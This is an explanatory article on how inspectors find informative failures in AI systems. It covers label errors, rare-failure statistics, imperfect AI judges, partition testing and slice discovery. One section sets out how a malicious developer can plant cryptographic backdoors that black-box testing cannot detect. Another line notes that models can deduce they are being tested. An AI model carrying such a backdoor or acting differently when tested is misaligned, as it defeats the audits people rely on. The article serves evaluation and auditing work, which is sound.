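# Finding informative failure examples in AI systems: why it is hard, and how manual viewing, adversarial search and generative sampling compare

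## What it means to inspect an AI system through examples

Inspecting an AI system through examples means looking at particular inputs, seeing what the system does with each, and drawing conclusions about how it behaves in general. Developers do this to find bugs, and auditors do it to judge whether a system is fit for release. Examples are useful because anyone can look at a photograph and the network's answer for it, while nobody can read the millions or billions of numbers in a modern neural network as rules. The most informative examples are usually failures, but a good system produces few of them, and many apparent failures turn out not to be failures.

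The toy example in *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a corgi or a loaf of bread, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The classifier is the target model, meaning the AI system under inspection. An input distribution specifies which inputs occur and how often. Here it might be the photos that people take of dogs and of baking. "Rare" and "typical" are defined only relative to an input distribution, and photos from a vet's waiting room would have a very different distribution from photos from a bakery. A test set is a finite collection of inputs, each with a supposedly right answer (its label), that developers keep out of training and use to score the model. Accuracy is the share of the test set on which the model's answer matches the label.

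For each photo, the classifier returns two probabilities that add up to one, and the larger is its prediction confidence. Confidence is harder to define for language models, because it can mean either the probability the model assigns to its answer or the number it writes when asked how sure it is.

A behaviour is anything a yes-or-no test on the output can detect. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write B(o) = 1 when an output o shows the behaviour, for example when a reply contains usable instructions for making chlorine gas. A failure is a behaviour that the inspector counts as wrong. An image classifier's even split between "corgi" and "bread" is a behaviour, but hardly a failure if the photo is unclear. A correct label settles whether the classifier is wrong about a corgi, but a person or another model has to judge a chatbot's reply, and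 either can make mistakes.

### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose two models each get half of a test set right. They may fail on the same half or on opposite halves, and accuracy is 50% either way. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older statistic called error consistency. Take the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, c_obs, and compare it with the share one would expect if their errors were unrelated. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ that expected share is c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and error consistency is

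k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For the two 50% models, c_exp is 0.5, so k is 1 if they fail on the same half and −1 if they fail on opposite halves. For two 90% models, chance alone produces 82% agreement, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the full probabilities, because a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.99 behaves differently from one that gives it 0.51. They found that language models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, which weakens the case for relying on a second model to catch what the first one misses.

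In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several medical image classifiers, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. Apart from two models on one dataset, statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy between the copies. Yet the copies disagreed about individual patients, on anywhere from 1.2% of images (blood cells) to 50% (breast ultrasound). Some of this reflects small test sets. One group of ultrasound models differed in measured accuracy by up to 16%, and more test data might have shown that some were more accurate than others, but an inspector has to work with the test set that exists. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), an earlier study that included data on criminal reoffending, reports a competing model of nearly equal accuracy that reversed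 the prediction for 17% of individuals.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in their confidence as well as in their errors. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small language models on MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option exam. Mistral-7B got 27.5% right and Qwen-2.5-7B got 25.9%. Their calibration errors, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence, were 0.125 for Mistral and 0.315 for Qwen, so Qwen's probabilities were far more misleading. When the researchers asked both models to state their confidence in words, the errors rose to 0.707 for Mistral and 0.673 for Qwen, which reversed the ranking and left both models' stated confidence too inaccurate to be useful.

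An AI system's errors are especially worrying when it makes them with high confidence. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) calls inputs that produce such errors unknown unknowns, in contrast to known unknowns, which can be identified by the system's low confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) illustrates them with pictures of white dogs. Sorting inputs by confidence, the obvious way to look for errors, ranks these among the safest. Zhou, one of the Bayes-TrEx researchers, warned in MIT News' *More transparency and understanding into machine behaviors* that people trust high confidence, so such mistakes can go unnoticed until they have done extensive damage.

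A model with higher overall accuracy can be less accurate when it is confident. Booth and colleagues compared two classifiers of handwritten digits. Both were trained on labelled photographs of digits, and the second was also trained on unlabelled handwriting. The second was more accurate overall, 71% against 61%. But on newly generated images that each model classified with high confidence, the second was right 72% of the time and the first 80%. The confident-answer figures come from only ten hand-labelled images per digit for each model, so the eight-point gap is weak evidence of a difference that overall accuracy could not have shown.

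Test accuracy measures performance only on the distribution the test set came from. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on the test set and the second 88.6%. On web pages about the same subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The first had learned to rely on words such as "Posting" and "Host" in the message headers, which have nothing to do with religion.

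### What makes an example informative

Inspectors look at individual cases to fill these gaps, but most cases help very little. An informative example is plausible under the input distribution, triggers the behaviour being studied, and shows something that the examples already collected do not. If the inspector is looking for failures, it is also a true failure rather than a labelling error.

Plausibility matters because an input can meet the inspector's criterion and still be one the classifier will almost never receive. For example, an inspector may want to see images to which the corgi-or-bread classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 for each answer. One method is to start from an arbitrary image and alter its pixels until the two probabilities are equal, but practically nobody will ever submit the resulting image. Another is to find a natural photograph of a dog that looks like a loaf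 and gets the same probabilities. Both images belong to the same level set, the set of all inputs that receive a given confidence, but only the photograph shows where the boundary between dog and bread lies for the photos the classifier will receive. Similarly, pixel changes that turn a confident "corgi" into a confident "bread" expose a weakness but reveal little about ordinary use. An inspector worried about attackers would reasonably disagree, since attackers choose their inputs, but that inspector has a different input distribution in mind and should say so.

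The second requirement matters because a model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled image is marked wrong, as is every other good model. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how this affects a search for hard cases in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. Of all the images, 11.1% carry a wrong label, compared with 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of these shared failures, another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, and only 11% are clean single-object images for which no model named anything present. An inspector who looks for the hardest images by collecting those that every model gets wrong will therefore find mostly labelling errors.

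If π is the share of wrong labels overall, f the share of images that pass the screen and c the share of wrongly labelled images that pass, then the error rate among the images that pass is θ = πc/f. With Guo's figures, roughly a fifth of the mislabelled images pass, against fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Tightening the screen raises the error rate further, by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of images that pass is halved. Having people pick out clear single-object images after the screen is a partial remedy. ImageNet-A, a published set of images that one classifier failed, was built this way and has about 10% wrong labels, no worse than the parent collection. However, its builders also restricted the answers to 200 of the 1,000 classes, which by Guo's measurements lowers the error rate by itself.

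The same thing happens with handwritten digits, where there are few enough images to check by eye. Booth and colleagues examined the 84 test images from MNIST, the standard digit dataset, that their classifier got wrong with at least 85% confidence. Sixty were mislabelled, including all of those labelled 2, which were plainly other digits.

Text benchmarks also contain wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces them to construction rules that reward a response for meeting a surface constraint, errors inherited from older datasets, and questions with no single best answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier work in which error-ridden benchmarks could lead practitioners to pick the worse model. The scoring program can also mark correct answers wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee saw accuracy on a science exam fall from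 71–90% to 10–20% when they asked models to reason before answering, because the scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. Changing only the scorer removed most of the drop.

The inspector has to check whether each input triggers the behaviour in question, since search methods return near misses. Booth and colleagues searched for computer-rendered scenes that a classifier would confidently but wrongly label as containing two cylinders. Its confidence on the results averaged only 0.545, so although some of the scenes may be interesting, they are not confident errors.

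How much another example adds depends on what the earlier ones have already shown. Twenty photos of the same corgi in the same basket amount to one finding. Ribeiro and colleagues formalised this as the pick step, which takes a person willing to look at B examples and chooses the B that together cover the most important features behind the model's predictions. A feature counts once, however many chosen examples display it. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, but adding whichever example contributes most at each step guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Bansal and Weld apply the idea to failures. Earlier work valued each discovered error independently, whereas they score a set of errors by how well it accounts for the queries one expects to receive. This seems right for an audit, because a few errors that represent the range of expected queries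 are more useful than many from one unusual part of it.

### Choosing the input before explaining it

Much of the research on understanding neural networks tries to explain single predictions. For images, the best-known kind of explanation is the saliency map, which marks the regions where a change would most affect the output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) stresses that such a map is only a local explanation, and that changing a single pixel may produce a quite different map.

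An explanation of this kind needs an input to explain. One rendered scene in Booth and colleagues' work contained only cubes and cylinders, yet the classifier predicted a sphere with 97.1% confidence. A saliency map highlighted a small red cylinder, and when the researchers deleted that cylinder, confidence in the sphere dropped to 0.1%. Few explanations of this kind are more satisfying, but the researchers had to find the scene before they could produce it.

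The inputs usually come from the test set, mostly because it is already available. Booth and colleagues described their work as the first, to their knowledge, devoted to finding interesting inputs. That somewhat overstates its novelty, since the pick step and the search for unknown unknowns both date from 2016, though the pick step only chooses among examples someone already has.

Choosing examples carelessly also leads to false generalisations. In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) studied a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" received an importance score of 0.48, which suggests a rule that words at least as positive as "memorable" score at least 0.48. Across the data, the rule held 3.1% of the time. To make it hold 90% of the time, they had to widen the range of scores to between −0.01 and 1, which made the rule almost uninformative.

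### Three ways to find examples

In manual viewing, people look through existing test examples or transcripts of past use to learn how the target model behaves. The inputs are real, so there is little reason to doubt that they are plausible, but people can only see how the model behaves on inputs that the collection contains. For example, Booth and colleagues found only 12 digits in MNIST's 10,000-digit test set on which their classifier's confidence was split roughly evenly between two answers.

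Adversarial search optimises or steers inputs until the target model fails, regardless of how often such inputs occur. This can mean making small changes to the pixels of an image to fool a classifier, but for language models it increasingly means using another model to talk to the target. In Petri, an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, an auditor model receives a written instruction about what to investigate, plans an approach and carries out the conversation. A judge model then scores the transcripts so that people can read the most concerning ones.

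Generative sampling uses a model of the input distribution to draw new inputs that make the target model behave in a chosen way. Methods of this type, such as Bayes-TrEx, aim to sample these inputs in proportion to their probability. The results therefore depend on how accurately the generative model represents the input distribution.

### Whether a failure can happen, and how often it does

An inspector may want to know whether a failure can happen at all, or how prevalent it is, meaning the share of inputs or uses on which it occurs. One verified example is enough to show that the failure can happen. Searching without finding one doesn't rule it out, however long the search, and Booth and colleagues worry that such a search will leave people with too much trust in the model. To measure prevalence, the inspector also has to specify a distribution of inputs.

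Language models blur the line, because the same query can produce different outputs on different tries. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour. Over a batch of n queries they define the worst-query risk as the largest of these probabilities, which is close to asking whether the thing can happen. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold. A further quantity, aggregate risk, is the chance of at least one bad output when each query runs once:

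1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high while the other two are low, since small probabilities add up over a large deployment.

Current tools divide along the same line. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, recommend Petri for discovering what behaviours exist and their own tool, Bloom, for measuring how widespread a known one is. Bloom generates many scenarios around a behaviour, runs the target model through them, and reports the share of conversations that a judge scores at 7 or more out of 10. This rate applies to scenarios that a model invented to elicit the behaviour, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the true prevalence is generally unknown. When they tested models instructed to behave oddly, the results depended heavily on the conversation partner. For one quirk, steadily increasing pep, the odd and normal models' scores differed by about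 1 point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 was the partner, and by around 6 points with other partners. Anthropic also notes that models can often deduce that they are in a test, and that researchers then no longer see how the model behaves in general.

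## Theoretical limits on finding rare failures

Suppose that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the judge never makes a mistake. An inspector who tests random inputs will still usually miss a rare failure. Let p be the failure's prevalence, and draw n inputs independently from the input distribution. Each input avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, so all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

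1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is the formula for aggregate risk when every query has the same probability, because a test run is a small, monitored deployment.

If a failure occurs on 1 input in 100,000, testing 10,000 random inputs (the size of the MNIST test set) gives about a 9.5% chance of seeing it. Testing 100,000 inputs yields one failure on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 63%. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 inputs. For a failure rate p, the required number of inputs n satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

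A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses will happen about 1,000 times a day in a service with 100 million daily uses. A test of 10,000 inputs will most likely miss it, because the test covers only as much use as the service gets in about nine seconds. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if a billion people run AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

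### What a clean test allows one to conclude

If n random inputs produce no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. This is the largest p that would give a clean result at least 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for n above 30.

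For 10,000 clean inputs the bound is 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that leaves room for 30,000 failures a day.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and its 95% confidence level is not the probability that the true rate lies below that bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, meaning an assumption about how likely different failure rates were before the test. The choice of prior matters a lot when the test finds no failures. After n clean trials, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of about 1/n, while the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives about half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) therefore recommends including existing knowledge in the prior, and warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. For example, a developer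 who hired enough staff to handle 30,000 failures a day purely because of the rule of three would be planning for the upper bound instead of the number of failures they expect.

Random testing also cannot distinguish between very small probabilities. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) note that when p is far below 1/n, the observed failure rate is almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They argue that the difference matters because the input distribution can change, particularly when people are trying to break the model, and very rare inputs can become common.

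A developer may not know the input distribution. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, list reasons for this in ordinary software: a new product has no usage record, usage changes over time, and users differ in how they use it. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only on the distribution the test inputs came from, which may differ from the distribution in actual use.

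### Rare failures and imperfect judges

Even after collecting enough transcripts to include rare failures, someone still has to find them. Suppose that a million transcripts contain 10 real failures, and that a judge catches 98% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of everything else (the 1% is illustrative). The judge flags about 10 real failures and 10,000 other transcripts. An auditor who opens a flagged transcript at random has roughly a one in a thousand chance of seeing a real failure.

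In general, if s is the share of real failures the judge catches and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

When failures are much rarer than false alarms, the share of flags that are correct is close to sp/f, where s is the share of failures caught, p is the failure rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If one transcript in 100,000 contains a failure, catching every failure instead of 98% of them would add one true flag every five million transcripts. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false flags from every million. *The First Positive* (2022) works through a similar calculation for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, every positive result is correct. With one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are correct, and lowering the test's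 sensitivity from 100% to 90% reduces that only to 4.5%.

The rule of three also limits how well testing can show that a judge's false-alarm rate is low enough. A judge that raises no false alarms on 13,000 harmless transcripts could still have a false-alarm rate of 3 in 13,000. At that rate, it would raise about 230 false alarms per million transcripts, compared with 10 real failures.

The judge in the example is still useful for finding failures, since it reduces a million transcripts to 10,000 and loses almost none of the failures. But its raw flag rate is a thousand times the true failure rate, so it can't be used to measure prevalence unless someone checks the flags. If a second judge checked them and its errors were independent of the first judge's, only about 100 false flags would remain, and a third independent judge would leave about one. But the shared mistakes that Goel and colleagues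 measured make independence unlikely, so many more false flags would probably remain.

### The limits of testing critical software

Decades ago, aviation engineers faced both problems, impractically long tests and unjustified assumptions of independence. Some aircraft equipment had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order in software. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or one failure every 10¹⁰ hours, the expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years when testing a single copy. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate.

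They then examined two ways around the problem. One was to use reliability growth models, which predict future reliability from how much a program has improved with each bug fix. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would meet the target. But each remaining bug is rarer than the last, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

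Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, then two of them fail together on about 3p² of inputs, or 3 in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing also can't confirm independence when failures are this rare. If joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour when independence would imply about 10⁻¹⁰, a century of testing will most likely show none, and the engineers will believe the lower rate. An auditor who relies on several AI judges is in much the same position, because testing can't confirm that the judges' rare failures are independent.

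In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also considered arguments from good engineering practice and from combining different kinds of evidence. They concluded that even the combined evidence would often fall several orders of magnitude short of what some real applications required.

The million-year figure doesn't carry over directly to AI models, because it assumes flight software that processes ten inputs a second in real time. Butler and Finelli's calculations give only 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second. A language model developer can run thousands of conversations at once, so the 300,000 needed for a one-in-100,000 failure are feasible. A one-in-a-billion failure requires three billion, and the judge has to be reliable on all of them. Littlewood and Strigini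 made a similar observation about ordinary software in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵; what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

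### Dividing the inputs into classes

Random testing ignores everything the tester knows about the program. Partition testing tries to use that knowledge by dividing the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and testing some inputs from each. A standard textbook by Myers called random testing probably the poorest method available, while another recommended it for a program's final tests. *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) compared the two methods in simulations and found surprisingly little difference.

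Write θᵢ for the failure rate in class i and nᵢ for the number of tests there. Partition testing finds at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ (1 − θ₂)^n₂ … (1 − θₖ)^nₖ.

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) begins with the case most favourable to partitioning. The tester divides the inputs into k equally likely classes and runs one test in each, and every failure lies in a single class. If the program always fails on that class, partition testing is certain to find the problem, while k random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which approaches 63% as k grows. In this model, perfect partitioning therefore improves the chance of detection only from about 63% to 100% for large k.

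In Duran and Ntafos's model, each class of inputs had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise had a rate below 4.9%. In a case with 25 classes, 32 random tests were as effective as one test per class. Hamlet and Taylor varied the numbers and found random testing at least 80% as effective as partition testing every time. But they doubted the model because its programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far too often for released software. Gutjahr (1999) objected that testers do not know the failure rates in advance, and that treating the rates as uncertain makes partition testing look better than it does in these comparisons.

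A safe way to use classes is to give each a number of tests proportional to its size. The expected number of failures found is then the same as in random testing, and the chance of finding at least one is never lower, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Chen and colleagues report a proof that, under certain conditions, no other allocation beats random testing regardless of where the failures are, so whether another allocation does better depends on their location.

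Hamlet and Taylor also found in their simulations that partition testing had a clear advantage over random testing only when it put more tests where failures were likely. Passing such tests adds little confidence about how the program will perform in normal use, because the tests do not represent that use. But Hamlet and Taylor accepted that partition testing is the only option for catastrophic failures, since random tests may not find these failures before users do.

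### When failures cluster

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's conversations are very long, and that all its failures occur in these. An overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000 then means a rate of 1 in 1,000 among long conversations. Testing 10,000 random conversations gives the same 9.5% chance of finding a failure as before, and allocating the tests in proportion to class size hardly changes it. If the inspector suspects long conversations and spends half the tests on them, the chance rises to 99.3%. If the suspicion is wrong and all the failures are in shorter conversations, the chance falls to about 5%. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, which is a strong argument for testing more heavily where the inspector suspects failures.

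The inspector can still recover the prevalence by multiplying the failure rate among long conversations by their 1% share of use. Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual samples. Multilevel splitting instead reaches a rare failure through a series of more common, less severe events. Wu and Hilton, and later Yang and colleagues, used importance sampling to estimate probabilities down to about one in a billion in fairly small language models.

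The formula for random sampling doesn't apply here, because the inspector is no longer sampling at random. This approach depends instead on failures clustering in places that someone can identify. They can often be expected to cluster because one mistaken rule affects every input it applies to, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on words in message headers. Hamlet and Taylor give the example of a programmer who worries that a program will fail when two entries land in the same slot of a table, and it usually does.

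Theory cannot establish how a real model's failures are distributed. The formulas need failure rates as inputs, and the simulations of partition testing had to invent them. Hamlet and Taylor observe that a partition isolating every fault always exists, but finding it requires knowing the faults. Guided sampling has the same weakness. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their importance sampling methods need to find examples of the behaviour and will probably fail when these are hard to find.

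### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A malicious developer can make rare failures very hard to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on its own data and finds it accurate, but Snoogle has included a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with the right key change the classifier's decision by slightly altering the application. Snoogle could sell customers a service that adjusts the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves the loan.

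The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but forging one without the secret key should be computationally infeasible. In outline, Snoogle adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check fails on practically every application, and the classifier gives its usual answer. When small details of the application encode a valid signature, the answer changes.

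To find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, the bank would have to forge a signature. Testing more random applications, optimising the inputs or dividing them into classes won't help, so this limit is far stronger than the one on random sampling. Even an inspector who has seen some of Snoogle's altered applications cannot make a new one. If somebody noticed an odd decision on an altered application in the bank's records, the inspector could still rerun that application.

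The result assumes that secure signature schemes exist, that the inspector has only a realistic amount of computing power, and that the inspection is "black-box", meaning that the inspector can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot examine the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues call black-box undetectability a relatively weak guarantee. They also prove a "white-box" version, in which the inspector sees the weights and the training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. That proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, and assumes that certain problems about lattices and about hidden patterns in random data are hard to solve. In this version, Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers used in the prescribed training procedure. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends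 white-box undetectability to networks whose developer has scrambled their code with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique.

Someone has to plant these backdoors, and the proofs give no reason to think that failures arising by accident in ordinary training are hidden this well. An inspector who trusts the developer can reasonably focus on other problems. But if the inspector doesn't trust the developer, no amount of black-box testing, however clever, can rule out a backdoor.

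Goldwasser and colleagues therefore look for defences that work without detecting the backdoor. The client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the developer ran the agreed training procedure, but this is much harder to arrange when the client is also paying for the developer's expertise. Training the finished model a little further may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the client knows how large the hidden changes to the input can be. But a developer who knows what noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it, and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor might then also make the classifier useless on honest applications.

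## Studies of people and models reading examples

Most failures are not deliberately hidden, and looking for them by manual viewing takes the least effort. Booth and colleagues manually viewed the test sets of three image classifiers as a baseline for their own sampling method. They looked for wrong answers given with at least 85% confidence, and for images on which the classifier split its confidence roughly evenly between two answers.

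Of the 84 confident mistakes on MNIST described earlier, 60 were labelling errors and 24 were real failures. Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, produced 802 confident mistakes in 10,000 images. The researchers relabelled 93 of them, all three from the trousers class and ten from each of the other classes. They count 42 as mislabelled in their main text but 52, which they call a majority, in their appendix. The lower number is probably right, because one of their tables lists 51 real misclassifications, which leaves 42 of the 93. Neither number can be scaled up to all 802, because the sample wasn't proportional to the number of mistakes in each class.

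The third classifier counts objects in CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The labels come from the rendering program's record of each scene, so they contain no labelling errors. In 15,000 test scenes, the classifier made 28 confident mistakes of the four kinds the researchers looked for: it wrongly reported one cylinder 15 times, one cube 8 times, one sphere 5 times and two cylinders zero times. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound, the rate of the two-cylinder mistake could still be as high as one in 5,000 scenes.

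Ambiguous images were also scarce, and they covered few pairs of classes. Ten digits form 45 pairs, and the 12 ambiguous MNIST images covered only 10 of them. Fashion-MNIST had 162 ambiguous images, but they covered only 12 pairs. The sampling method found examples for 38 pairs in MNIST and 28 in Fashion-MNIST. An inspector who wanted to see where the classifier draws the line between two particular digits would usually find no example in the test set.

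### When the test is wrong

MNIST has unusually few label errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Having people check every example would have cost too much, so they used models to choose the candidates. A model predicts the label of each example without having trained on it. The method uses the disagreements between the predictions and the official labels to estimate how many labels in the set are wrong. It flags that many examples, starting with those where the model gives the official label much less probability than some other answer. Five paid workers reviewed each flagged example the researchers checked, and it counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed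 with the label. On average, 51% of the flagged examples were errors.

For MNIST, the workers confirmed only 15 errors among 100 flagged digits, whereas Booth and colleagues counted 60 among 84. Part of the gap may come from the choice of digits, because the 15 is a lower bound and the two classifiers may have had trouble with different images. The judges also differed, since Booth and colleagues relabelled the images themselves, while Northcutt and colleagues kept the original label whenever three of five workers accepted it. Whether a sloppily written digit is mislabelled depends partly on who judges it, so the count of 60 is somewhat uncertain.

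The same lower bound for ImageNet is about 6%, roughly half the 11.1% that Guo obtained from images people relabelled twice. Evidently, a model-based filter misses a lot, people apply different standards, or both.

Wrong labels can also hide failures. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduce systematic labelling mistakes more often than smaller ones. On the mislabelled images, the larger models score better against the original labels and worse against the corrected ones. If annotators habitually label one kind of cat as another, a model that has learned to do the same is marked correct, so its mistakes are left out of the failures that people read. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet as it stands. But a 6% rise in the prevalence of originally mislabelled images would be enough for the small ResNet-18 to beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected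 labels.

Faulty questions and scoring programs, described earlier for language models, also affect tests of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Docent, a tool for searching transcripts, exposed benchmarks containing several unsolvable problems. The chip maker NVIDIA has since released AutoFA, an open-source tool that searches the records of failed test runs for the causes. PyTorchKR's *AutoFA* (2026) reports that, in the tool's example data for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, AutoFA's judge attributed 62 failures to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, and that all 62 came from 10 problems.

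Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an article written by an AI model, reports NVIDIA's figures for questions about pictures. On CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, 11% of failures were due to a wrong reference answer. Across four visual benchmarks, 8% of failures were due to defects in the task or the grader. These shares are far below the 71% for confident mistakes on MNIST, as Guo's formula would predict. As models improve, an inspector spends a larger share of reading time on errors in the test.

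*Verifying the Verifiers* tests AutoTriage, a system that uses AI judges to decide whether a failure on a programming task was caused by the agent or by the task itself. The paper reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the error consistency defined earlier, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. People agreed with one another at 0.929. The best AI judge, which could run the code and the tests, reached 0.833. Weaker models attributed failures to the task too often. This is the worse kind of error for an audit, because nobody will look again at a failure that has been written off as a faulty test.

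### From single errors to descriptions

After removing the faulty tests, the inspector can use slice discovery to look for patterns in the remaining mistakes. A slice is a subset of the data that a person can describe in a phrase, such as stop signs in snow, and on which the model does worse than usual. The algorithms start from an embedding, a list of numbers for each image that puts similar images close together. They then form clusters of similar images with a high error rate. The inspector does not need to guess in advance where the model is weak, but someone has to look at each cluster and describe it.

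In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can correctly describe a model's failures after looking at examples. They trained a model to detect everyday objects in photos, then ran two leading algorithms, DOMINO and PLANESPOT, on its results to produce groups of images called slices. Fifteen participants looked at 40 of these slices and, for each one, described a group of images on which they thought the model underperformed. For comparison, participants also saw random samples of the model's mistakes, which is roughly what someone inspecting the model without a tool would see.

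The researchers then checked each of the 180 hypotheses against the model. If D is the set of all images of one class of object and Φ is the part of it that fits the description, the performance gap is

Gap = (accuracy on D) − (accuracy on Φ),

and the hypothesis is correct if the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, for example 0.2. Finding every matching image by hand would have taken too long. The researchers therefore had a second model rank the images by how well they fitted the description, picked out up to 40 that really did fit, and compared the detector's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical images of the class. This makes each gap an approximation, and a different threshold would change how many hypotheses count as correct.

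Participants were more likely to form correct hypotheses from the algorithms' slices than from random mistakes, though the slices did not always help. Different people also often described the same slice differently, so when an audit relies on one reader's description, its findings can depend on who that reader is.

Johnson and colleagues also found no significant association between the number of images in a slice that fitted one description and the correctness of the participant's hypothesis. Earlier researchers had often treated a slice as good if most of its images fitted one description. Such a slice can mislead because it shows what the errors have in common, but not whether the correct answers share it. Suppose that a model misses 300 out of 1,000 stop signs, including 60 of the 200 that stand in snow. An algorithm that groups similar misses can easily return 20 pictures of missed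 signs, all in snow, even though the model misses 30% of signs both in snow and overall.

A company that acted on the snow hypothesis might waste a winter collecting photographs. Testing each description on new images, including ones the model gets right, can prevent this and takes little effort by comparison.

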